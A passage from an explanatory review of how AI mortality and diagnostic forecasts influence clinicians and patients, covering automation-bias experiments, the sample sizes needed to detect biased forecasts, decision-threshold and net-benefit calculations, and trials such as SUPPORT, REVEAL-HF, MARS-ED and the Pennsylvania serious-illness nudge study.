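| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Before seeing the AI's output, clinicians in this group had to acknowledge that a withheld prediction did not mean the disease was absent. Some may still have assumed that it did, or they may have focused on the diagnoses with a visible score. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

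Many hospitals show a mortality prediction only when it passes a threshold. If clinicians take the lack of an alert as reassurance, an optimistic tool can mislead them about patients for whom it displays nothing. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) cites a report that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. If that also holds for forecasts, clinicians would be less likely to catch an optimistic error than a pessimistic one.

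### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

AI training did not protect physicians from automation bias in a trial in Pakistan (Qazi et al., *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

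Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants averaged 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger than these differences.

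The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the physicians would have done alone. The 14-point difference therefore combines any harm from wrong advice with the loss of any benefit from right advice. The trial also tested wrong advice on particular cases rather than advice that was consistently biased in one direction.

### Sixty patients and a false label

Clinicians in these experiments never learned the patients' true diagnoses. They might correct a biased tool if they could see the results of following it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments.

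In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. They read that an AI had classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug, with 30 patients in each group. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not.

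The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the less sensitive ones.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, patients recovered 70% of the time with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the less sensitive ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

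To judge the drug, a physician has to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label. But a physician who follows the labels treats nearly everyone in one group and so leaves few patients for comparison. Combining the average treatment rates with the recovery rates gives a rough picture of what a typical physician saw:

| Experiment and label | Treated | Recovered with drug | Untreated | Recovered without drug |
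|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, less sensitive | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, less sensitive | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

In the second experiment, this physician saw 16 highly sensitive patients and eight less sensitive ones recover after taking the drug. The numbers differed only because the physician had treated twice as many highly sensitive patients. Someone who remembers the number of recoveries but not the rate would conclude that the AI was right. Highly sensitive patients recovered just as often without the drug, which was the best evidence against the label, but the physician had left only about seven of them untreated.

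In the first experiment, though, the physicians treated about 17 less sensitive patients, who recovered as often as the highly sensitive patients who took the drug. A careful count would have cast doubt on the labels. The physicians therefore seem to have collected lopsided evidence and made too little use of it. Those who gave the drug to more of the less sensitive patients rated it more effective in that group, which fits this account, though Vinas and colleagues note that the correlation does not prove it. In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

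It is less clear that the labels had this effect because they came from an AI. No group of physicians received the same labels from a human expert, and the researchers had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public when the task did not attribute the labels to AI. Physicians may trust any official-looking classification. Either way, the result would be much the same for a hospital with a wrong tool. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from every patient with a poor forecast, they will rarely see how such patients do with it. This problem is separate from any effect the forecast has on the outcome itself.

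### How many patients would one doctor need?

The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw each outcome immediately. A doctor who uses a six-month mortality forecast has to wait six months, and the forecast's error may be much smaller than that of a meaningless label. If a tool gives a 30% risk of death to patients whose true risk is 40%, ten outcomes would provide almost no evidence of the error, since four or more deaths in ten are common even when 30% is correct.

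The standard formula for comparing an observed rate with a predicted one gives the number of patients needed to detect the bias:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the tool's forecast and p₁ is the true risk. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set a 5% chance of a false alarm when the tool is right and an 80% chance of detecting the bias when it exists. With a forecast of 30% and a true risk of 40%, the doctor needs about 172 patients to detect the bias. A 20-point error would take about 44 patients and a five-point error about 676.

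An oncologist who sees one such patient a week would need more than three years to reach 172 patients, and another six months to learn the last outcomes. She would also have to record every forecast and find out about every death, including those of patients who had moved to another hospital. A hospital with 20 such oncologists would see 172 of these patients in about nine weeks. Within a year, it could therefore find a bias that none of its doctors could reliably detect alone.

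An absurd error is easier to notice than a biased forecast because it conflicts with something the doctor can already see. If a tool recommends much more of a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, the doctor can see the mistake by looking at the monitor. But if a tool forecasts 30% when the right figure is 40%, nothing in the patient's record conflicts with the forecast. A doctor might notice fairly quickly that the tool's forecasts tend to be lower than her own, but she can't tell which forecasts are wrong without knowing the patients' outcomes.

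People can learn to correct a consistent bias when they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, using only the AI's stated confidence. For one group, the researchers raised that confidence by one unit of log odds, more than twice the shift from 30% to 40%. This group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

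Those conditions were very favourable. Participants learned immediately whether each judgement was correct, and confidence was so much higher for right answers than for wrong ones that an ideal observer could have scored 97%. Prognostic tools distinguish much less clearly between patients who will die and those who will live.

People may not learn that a tool is unreliable without feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an LLM that gave either consistently right or consistently wrong advice on the early questions. When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, the LLM with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the LLM with the good record persuaded them 38% of the time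 and the one with the bad record 48%. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people did adjust without feedback, for instance when an adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. That again suggests that people can notice large errors unaided, but a doctor's own forecasts are rarely accurate enough to reveal a moderate bias.

### Hospitalists who could disagree

The closest evidence from real prognosis comes from a health system that used a deep-learning model to identify inpatients at high risk of death. Its alerts prompted hospitalists, the doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay, to discuss goals of care. Hospitalists could mark whether they agreed with an alert. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,830 responses from December 2020 to December 2024. Hospitalists disagreed with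 15.7% of the alerts, more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill, or had certain diagnoses such as COVID-19.

The hospitalists' disagreement did little to identify false alarms. The researchers compared two ways of narrowing the alerts, which started at a score of 25%. They either kept only the alerts the hospitalist agreed with or raised the threshold to 50%. Both methods predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of only about 0.55 to 0.57. For a yes-or-no judgement, that means the hospitalists' rate of disagreement was only about 10 to 14 percentage points higher for patients who survived than for patients who died. However, all the patients in the comparison already had high scores, which makes it harder for anyone to distinguish those who will die from those who will survive.

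Hospitalist agreement did identify more of the patients who later died than the higher threshold did. Documented goals-of-care discussions, palliative care referrals and changes to resuscitation orders were also more common after a hospitalist agreed, but hospitalists may have agreed most readily about patients for whom they were already considering these steps.

Responses like these would be a poor way to detect a directional bias. A hospitalist who thinks a patient's risk is 35% and one who thinks it is 25% may both agree that the patient is at high risk. If the model were too optimistic, many of its worst errors would involve patients who never triggered an alert, so no doctor would have a chance to disagree.

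### Warnings and nudges

Participants in these experiments made large errors despite general warnings. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study knew that the alerts could be wrong, and the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its flaws. The warning and the course may have helped somewhat, but neither study had a comparison group that went without them.

Qazi and colleagues designed a further randomised trial to test behavioural nudges, which are small changes to how information appears that leave the choice to the physician. The registry record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes two nudges. Physicians in the nudge group see a figure for the LLM's baseline accuracy and, for each case, a colour that signals how confident they can be in its recommendation.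 The comparison group sees the recommendations without these aids. The record predates enrolment and gives no results.

Colour signals could work well against the kind of error this trial targets, where some answers are wrong and others right, provided the uncertain colours appear mostly on the wrong answers. They seem less suited to a directional bias. If every forecast is ten points too low, no case needs a warning more than the others, and physicians can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which way to adjust.

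A general call for scepticism also reduces the benefit doctors get from accurate advice. If it lowers the weight they give the tool's advice from 0.5 to 0.3, a ten-point bias shifts their estimates by three points instead of five, but they lose two-fifths of the improvement they would have gained when the tool was right. A more useful warning would give the size and direction of the error, for example that 40% of patients with a forecast 30% risk of death have died. None of these experiments tested such a warning, and a hospital that had this information could recalibrate the tool instead.

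### Outside the written case

Most of these clinicians worked at a screen, could not consult a colleague or order another test, and knew that no real patient depended on their answer. In more realistic settings, people have caught more of a machine's errors.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, and could change them after seeing an AI's recommendation. For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from being carried out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rose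 to 92% when it included doctors who asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse argued for the unsafe dose, doctors gave in only 5% of the time.

Festor and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and they acknowledge that this could have made doctors more likely to stop them. Weight on advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. With only 38 doctors, the study could have missed a difference, but the result suggests that a doctor can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Eye-tracking of half the doctors showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations but did not go back to the chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

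De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions outside medicine. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm, such as the child's removal from home. After introducing it, the county discovered that a software fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, so some scores were too high or too low. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

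This is the best evidence that people can correct faulty forecasts on the job. But the staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they had a chance to spot what the tool had missed in a particular case. If the fault had lowered every score by the same amount, individual records would have been much less help in detecting it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that most research on automation bias uses diagnostic tasks. Research on forecasts more often finds algorithm aversion, where people stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Doctors may therefore be warier of a prognostic tool than the diagnostic experiments suggest. But aversion is a poor way to correct a bias, because when a patient given a 30% risk of death dies, the forecast can look like a mistake even if the tool is perfectly calibrated.

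Real wards also have pressures that the experiments lacked. Festor and colleagues' doctors, for example, had no time limit. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch errors when a system is usually reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. But interruptions and more complicated cases did not significantly change automation bias among Lyell and colleagues' students, so the effect of a busy ward is hard to predict.

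Colleagues and further tests would probably help less with prognosis than with diagnosis. A second doctor who has seen the same biased forecast is not an independent check. A scan or blood test can show that a patient does not have pneumonia, but no test can show that a patient's risk of dying within six months was 40% rather than 30%.

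## When does a changed estimate change what clinicians do?

Suppose a biased tool has lowered a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk by four points, and she has not noticed. She may still recommend the same care. The error changes her decision only if it moves her estimate across the threshold at which she would act.

### The probability at which acting pays

The threshold model locates that point by weighing what a patient could gain from an action against what the patient could lose. Take a serious-illness conversation. If the patient dies within six months, having talked in time is a benefit, B. If the patient lives much longer, an early conversation may have caused needless distress and used up clinic time, which is a harm, H. When the probability of death is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × B and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × H. The conversation is worth holding when the benefit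 is larger, which happens when

*p* > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the harm is 2 and the benefit is 3 on the same scale, the threshold is 2/5, or 40%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, it is 10%. Few doctors calculate it, but a doctor who recommends something for sicker patients and not for healthier ones has a threshold, even if it is imprecise.

Suppose a tool's forecasts of the risk of death are ten percentage points too low and doctors give them a weight of 0.4, so the doctors' own estimates fall by four points. With a threshold of 40% for having the conversation, a fall from 60% to 56% or from 20% to 16% doesn't change the decision. Only patients whom doctors would otherwise have put between 40% and 44% lose the conversation. If the estimates for 1,000 patients would otherwise have been spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that is 40 patients. If nearly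 all would have been below 15%, hardly any patients are affected, and if they would have clustered just above 40%, hundreds could be.

If the original estimates were right, each of those 40 patients loses little, because acting was only slightly better than not acting. The net gain from acting is (H + B) × (*p* − threshold), so at 42% it is 5 × 0.02, or 0.1, compared with a full benefit of 3. But the total loss grows faster than the bias. Doubling the shift to eight points doubles both the number of patients affected, to 80, and their average loss, to 0.2, so the total loss is four times as large.

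Whether a biased prognosis leads to too much or too little care depends on the kind of care. A tool that overestimates survival makes doctors less likely to offer care suited to patients near death, such as hospice, and more likely to offer treatments suited to patients with time to benefit, such as another course of chemotherapy.

### When a tool is worse than none

Net benefit applies the same reasoning to a whole group of patients. For a threshold *t*, it is

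net benefit = (flagged patients who die / all patients) − (flagged patients who survive / all patients) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

*t*/(1 − *t*) equals H/B, so it sets how much a needless action counts against a useful one. Nine needless conversations cancel out one useful conversation at a threshold of 10%, compared with 1.5 at a threshold of 40%.

Without a tool, a hospital can act on every patient or on none, and acting on none has a net benefit of zero. A tool is worth having only if its net benefit is higher than that of both policies.

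Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 500 have a true risk of death of 5%, 300 have a risk of 20% and 200 have a risk of 50%. A calibrated tool gives those figures. An optimistic tool divides everyone's odds of death by three and gives about 2%, 8% and 25%. A pessimistic tool multiplies the odds by three and gives about 14%, 43% and 75%. All three tools rank the patients in the same order.

| Policy | Flagged at 10% | Net benefit per 1,000 | Flagged at 40% | Net benefit per 1,000 |
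|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on everybody | 1,000 | 94 | 1,000 | −358 |
| Calibrated tool | 500 | 122 | 200 | 33 |
| Optimistic tool | 200 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic tool | 1,000 | 94 | 500 | −67 |

At the 10% threshold, the hospital would do better to hold the conversation with every patient than to follow the optimistic tool, which leaves out 300 patients with a one-in-five chance of dying. At the 40% threshold, it would do better to hold the conversation with no patients than to follow the pessimistic tool. In the other two cases, the biased tool is merely useless, because it flags every patient or none.

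These calculations assume that clinicians do what the probability implies. Several trials have tested whether they do.

### SUPPORT and REVEAL-HF

The first large test was SUPPORT (1995), the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments. Its trial phase enrolled 4,804 seriously ill patients in five US teaching hospitals. In the intervention group, doctors received a computed estimate of each patient's chances of surviving the next six months, and a specially trained nurse talked with patients, families and staff about prognosis and wishes for care. In that group, 40% of patients had discussed their wishes about resuscitation with a doctor, compared with 37% in the control group. Doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no earlier than in the control group, and patients who died spent about as many days in intensive care.

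*Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports the REVEAL-HF trial, which randomly assigned 3,124 patients at Yale New Haven Health System hospitals to usual care or a purely electronic alert. The alert appeared while a clinician was using the patient's record and gave the patient's risk of dying within a year, as a percentage and as a category from very low to very high. In the alert group, 38.9% of patients returned to hospital within 30 days or died within a year, compared with 39.3% in the usual-care group. Rates of heart failure prescriptions, defibrillator implantation and palliative care referral also did not differ significantly.

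The tool in this trial seems to have underestimated patients' risk of death. According to AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022), it put 25.1% of patients below a 5% risk, 48.7% between 5% and 15%, and 20% between 15% and 30%, which leaves about 6% above 30%. Even if every patient's risk had been at the top of its band, the average forecast would have been only about 21%. Actual one-year mortality was 27.1% in the alert group and 26.1% in the usual-care group, according to 2 Minute Medicine. At least 1.28 times as many patients died as the tool predicted, and about twice as many did if most risks were near the middle of their bands. The published bands may not cover every forecast that clinicians saw, since a typical patient set off nine alerts.

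The alert asked clinicians what they thought of the figure. In 63.6% of responses they were not sure, in 29.3% they thought it seemed appropriate, in 5.3% they called it too low, and in 1.7% they called it too high. The correct objection, that the figure was too low, was about three times as common as the opposite one, but objections were far too rare to cancel out the bias.

REVEAL-HF thus became, apparently by accident, a real-world trial of an optimistic tool. It found no sign of harm but could have missed some, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in deaths, calculated from the published mortality rates, runs from about two percentage points fewer in the alert group to four points more. The lower rate of palliative care referral in the alert group is slightly concerning. Among patients the tool rated as high risk, The Hospitalist reports that clinicians referred 23.4%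 in the usual-care group and 15.6% in the alert group. This difference could easily be chance, and it would be odd for a high-risk alert to discourage referral.

### Better forecasts, same plans

The MARS-ED trial tested RISKINDEX, a tool that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to predict death within 31 days, in the emergency department of a hospital in Maastricht. The researchers randomly assigned 1,303 adults to standard care with or without the score. Doctors saw the score after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score changed the plan for one of 644 patients. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

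Parikh and colleagues' experiment with written lung cancer cases had the same pattern. The algorithm made oncologists' survival estimates much more accurate, but only 1.3% of their 153 recommendations about advance care planning changed. Only one recommendation (0.7%) about referral to palliative care changed.

Before they saw the algorithm's forecast, the oncologists had already recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%, so they had little room to recommend more. For the man with the worst prognosis, the figures were 98.0% and 94.1%. But only 43.1% had recommended palliative care for the woman with the best prognosis, and almost none of the others changed their minds after seeing the forecast. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the forecasts did not move enough oncologists across a threshold, or that oncologists anchored on the decision they had just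 made. They also mention limits on staff and time, although these seem unlikely to constrain a recommendation about an imaginary patient.

Guidelines recommend both services for every patient in the study, whatever the prognosis, so an oncologist who followed them would have a threshold below all three cases and no reason to respond to the forecast. Yet referral fell from 94.1% to 43.1% as prognosis improved. The cases also differed in symptoms, but prognosis seems to influence these oncologists when the rest of the clinical picture changes with it, and much less when it changes by itself.

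### Six names and a text message

One of the few clear examples of changed behaviour comes from cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention but start times are random. Patients seen before their clinic's start date served as controls. The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients between June and November 2019.

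Every Thursday, an algorithm calculated the risk of death within 180 days for all patients with an appointment in the following week. Each clinician then received an email linking to a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, all with a risk of at least 10%. The list described them as patients who might benefit from a serious-illness conversation. The email also showed how many of these conversations the clinician had held in the past four weeks and how that number compared with colleagues' numbers. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician got a text reminder unless they had opted out for that patient.

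| Patients | Conversations, control | Conversations, intervention |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| High-risk | 3.6% | 15.2% |

After adjustment for clinic and period, the increase for high-risk patients was 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). The trial counted conversations by a template in the medical record, so some of the increase could reflect better record-keeping. Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because notes of any kind about advance care planning rose almost as much among high-risk patients, from 5.8% to 17.5%.

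The trial doesn't show how much of this came from the predictions, because no group of clinicians got the same reminders about patients chosen by a colleague or about unselected patients. The list and the text messages were new, but clinicians in the control period had already been getting weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year, so that comparison was probably not the main cause.

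The effect lasted. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found conversations at 13.5% of high-risk encounters, compared with 3.4% in the control period. The rate also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% among patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because the clinicians had got into the habit of thinking about prognosis.

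The evidence that care near death changed is weaker. Among patients who died, 7.5% in the intervention period had received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% in the control period. Manz and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.25, which would be a very large effect. But the raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.70, and that difference could easily arise by chance because only 24 patients in the control group had received such treatment. The result therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for clinic and period. Deaths in hospital, admissions to intensive care and use of hospice did not change significantly.

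### Why the probability alone did so little

Clinicians may have ignored the number. Tariq Ahmad, who led REVEAL-HF, acknowledged that many clinicians pay little or no attention to electronic alerts. The cardiologist Harriette Van Spall, discussing the results at a conference, said that many find such alerts more annoying than informative, according to The Hospitalist.

Low attention cannot be the whole explanation, though, because an alert worked in PROMPT-HF, which Ahmad also led. The alert appeared while clinicians were entering orders, as Patient Care Online's *PROMPT-HF* describes, and it concerned the medicines that guidelines recommend for heart failure. Clinicians who got it were 1.41 times as likely to add a recommended class of medicine as those who did not. I.M. Matters (2022) reports that 36.2% of patients in the alert group had a class added or a dose raised, compared with 26.2%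 of the others. Clinicians apparently read some alerts, at least when they can act on them immediately.

In MARS-ED, the tool often gave doctors information they did not already have. The RISKINDEX score matched the doctor's expectation for only 46.8% of patients, and was higher than expected for 26.6% and lower for 24.6%. It also ranked patients by risk better than the doctors did, with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' answers to three questions. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* lists the questions, which asked doctors whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days, and to rate their concern and the severity of the illness from 1 to 10. The surprise question allows only yes or no, which limits how well it can rank patients, but the two ratings did little better. In the lung cancer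 experiment, the oncologists' accuracy improved, so they too must have received information they lacked. The explanation that clinicians already knew what the tools predicted therefore fails for both studies, and it is at best unproven for REVEAL-HF, where most clinicians said they were unsure about the forecast.

The shortage of patients near a decision threshold explains more. In REVEAL-HF, the tool put nearly three-quarters of patients below a 15% risk. If clinicians would refer a patient to palliative care at a one-year risk of 40 or 50%, very few forecasts were close enough to that threshold to affect the decision. The tool's optimistic bias may have further reduced the number of high forecasts. In the emergency department in Maastricht, only 6.9% of patients died within a month, so an accurate forecast would have been low for most of them.

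Many of the decisions may have had no risk threshold at which treatment would change. Most of the patients in REVEAL-HF had a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat, and Van Spall said there were no treatments for it that a risk score would change. If a doctor would prescribe the same medicines at a risk of 5% as at 50%, neither a better estimate nor a biased one will affect the prescription. Ahmad and colleagues similarly wrote of the "limited utility of an information-alone approach", and Healio (2022) reports their suggestion that clinicians may need advice on what to do.

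Trials that paired a risk estimate with a specific action have done better. In COACH, ten Ontario hospitals gave emergency doctors a risk tool for heart failure and a standard programme of follow-up care for patients who needed it, and HCPLive reports that patients benefited. In the Pennsylvania trial, clinicians were told which conversation to hold, with whom and on which day.

SUPPORT doesn't fit this account well. Its nurses were responsible for making sure that forecasts led to conversations, but conversations barely increased. The two trials differed in many ways, including the setting. SUPPORT's patients were acutely ill in hospital, while the Pennsylvania patients were coming to planned appointments with clinicians who had trained in this type of conversation. Who receives the prompt may also matter, since in Pennsylvania it went directly to the person who had to start the conversation.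 This is a guess, and comparing two trials a quarter of a century apart can't settle it.

A warning can also work without prescribing an action. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) involved 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. An AI read the patients' electrocardiograms, and physicians received a report and warning messages about patients it classified as being at high risk of dying. The trial met its primary outcome, a reduction in deaths. This system interrupted physicians only about high-risk patients, whereas REVEAL-HF sent alerts for everyone, most of which reported a low risk. Physicians may also have had more options, because some of the conditions that produce a high-risk electrocardiogram are treatable.

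The timing of the forecast may also matter, though no trial has tested this directly. In MARS-ED and the lung cancer experiment, clinicians stated a plan before they saw the forecast, so changing it meant overruling themselves. Clinicians in Pennsylvania received their list days before the appointment.

Clinicians also do not always act on a forecast they agree with. In *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024), hospitalists in Indiana received a message about each of 42 newly transferred patients whom a model had flagged as at risk of dying within 30 days. The hospitalists agreed that all 42 were at risk, but planned to discuss goals of care or call in palliative care for only nine, compared with four of 42 earlier patients for whom no message was sent. The paper reports this difference as highly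 significant (P < 0.001), but a standard test on those counts gives a P value of about 0.13, so the difference may well be due to chance.

### Who gets flagged at a fixed cut-off

When a tool only displays a probability, as in REVEAL-HF and MARS-ED, a directional bias probably does little harm on average, for the same reason that an accurate forecast did little good. The exceptions are patients near the threshold for an action the doctor might take or withhold, such as the 71-year-old man with lung cancer. Trials that average over thousands of patients, most of them far from any threshold, would be unlikely to detect harm to these few.

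An alert with a fixed cut-off is different because clinicians may never see the estimate. Manz and colleagues list what the dashboard showed clinicians in the 2020 trial: the patient's identity, any earlier conversations and a box for opting out of the reminder. They do not mention the probability, and clinicians could not discount a number they were not shown. The hospital's software applied the cut-off before the clinician was involved, so the tool's bias carried over fully into the selection of patients.

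The published figures allow a rough estimate of an optimistic tool's effect in these clinics. A quarter of the high-risk encounters had a predicted risk of 20% or less. A tool that halved every probability would have put all of those at or below the 10% floor and removed about a quarter of the names from the lists. Over 40 weeks, the intervention raised conversations by 10.1 percentage points for flagged patients and by 2.1 points for the rest, so losing a flag would mean about eight fewer conversations per 100 encounters. For every 1,000 encounters originally on the lists, 250 would lose the flag, and about 20 of the 135 conversations would not take place. This assumes that a flag has the same effect for patients just above the cut-off as for the average flagged patient, which may overstate the loss, because clinicians probably talk more readily to the sickest.

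No single clinician would notice this. The lists would be a little shorter, and the names still on them would all look right.

A pessimistic tool would instead add patients with a true risk of 6 or 7% to the lists, and some clinicians would spend their time on less urgent conversations or begin to opt out of reminders. The cap of six names limits this effect. It seems to have kept some patients off the lists in the trial already, because at least a quarter of all encounters had a predicted risk of 12% or more but only about 16% counted as high-risk. In a system with no cap, a pessimistic tool could double the number of alerts, and clinicians who think most of them are false may stop reading them altogether.

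The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of cut-off. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) built three models from the records of the same Pennsylvania health system. The models had almost equal AUROCs, from 0.86 to 0.88. The researchers then set each model's cut-off so that it flagged 2% of patients.

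| Model | Cut-off that flags 2% | Flagged patients who died within six months | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 15% | 49.4% | too optimistic throughout |
| Random forest | 27% | 51.3% | too optimistic above 30% |
| Logistic regression | 33% | 44.7% | too pessimistic above 30% |

If the hospital had chosen a 30% cut-off on principle, regardless of which model it installed, logistic regression would have flagged slightly more than 2% of patients, random forest fewer and gradient boosting far fewer. With an uncalibrated model, a 30% cut-off is only a point on that model's scale, not a judgement about the level of risk at which a conversation becomes worthwhile.

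The same problem arises when a hospital buys its tool. *Use of Risk Models to Predict Death in the Next Year* (2017) applied two heart failure models to the same 10,930 outpatients. One predicted that 9.7% would die within a year and the other predicted 17.5%. The actual figure was 15.9%. At any fixed cut-off in the range where most of these patients' predicted risks fall, the first model would flag considerably fewer of them, so a hospital that switched models would change who gets an alert without deciding to.

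Once a patient is over the cut-off, the exact probability seems to matter much less. In a pilot of an older version of the gradient boosting model, the same researchers gave 15 clinicians weekly lists of patients with a predicted risk of at least 30%. The clinicians judged a conversation about goals appropriate for 100 of the 171 patients they assessed. The average predicted risk was 67% for those patients and 64% for the others, a difference that was not significant. The clinicians therefore screened the list using something other than the model's probability.

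Hospitals can avoid some of this by flagging a fixed number of patients, starting with those at highest risk. A bias that doesn't affect the ranking then doesn't change who is flagged. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that used risk scores in this way. When several low-priority patients were waiting and there were too few ambulances, the scores helped dispatchers choose who should get the first one, which depends only on the order of the scores.

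Ranking patients doesn't correct a bias that affects one group. For example, PREDICT greatly overestimated survival for older women with several other illnesses. A tool with the same fault would rank such patients too low, and with only six places, they would lose theirs to healthier patients.

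## How do prognostic probabilities change what patients and families choose?

Patients have decision thresholds too, which depend on what they would put up with for a chance of more life. An oncologist may recommend the same chemotherapy whether the risk of death is 30% or 40%, while her patient might accept it at one figure and refuse it at the other. Most of the evidence on how patients respond to these probabilities predates AI tools, and doctors or interviewers gave them the numbers.

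### Resuscitation before and after hearing the odds

*The influence of the probability of survival on patients' preferences* (Murphy and colleagues, 1994) reports interviews with 287 patients aged 60 or over at a geriatrics practice in Denver. When asked about a cardiac arrest during an acute illness, 41% said they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). After the patients learned that 10 to 17% of people in that situation survive to leave hospital, the share who wanted CPR fell to 22%. For a cardiac arrest during a chronic illness, with less than a year left to live, the chance of survival was 0 to 5%, and the share who wanted CPR fell from 11% to 5%.

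The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the odds, so some of the drop could reflect second thoughts or a wish to please the interviewer. The patients were also answering about a hypothetical cardiac arrest. Still, the number who wanted CPR fell by nearly half within one interview, which is hard to explain unless hearing the odds changed some patients' minds.

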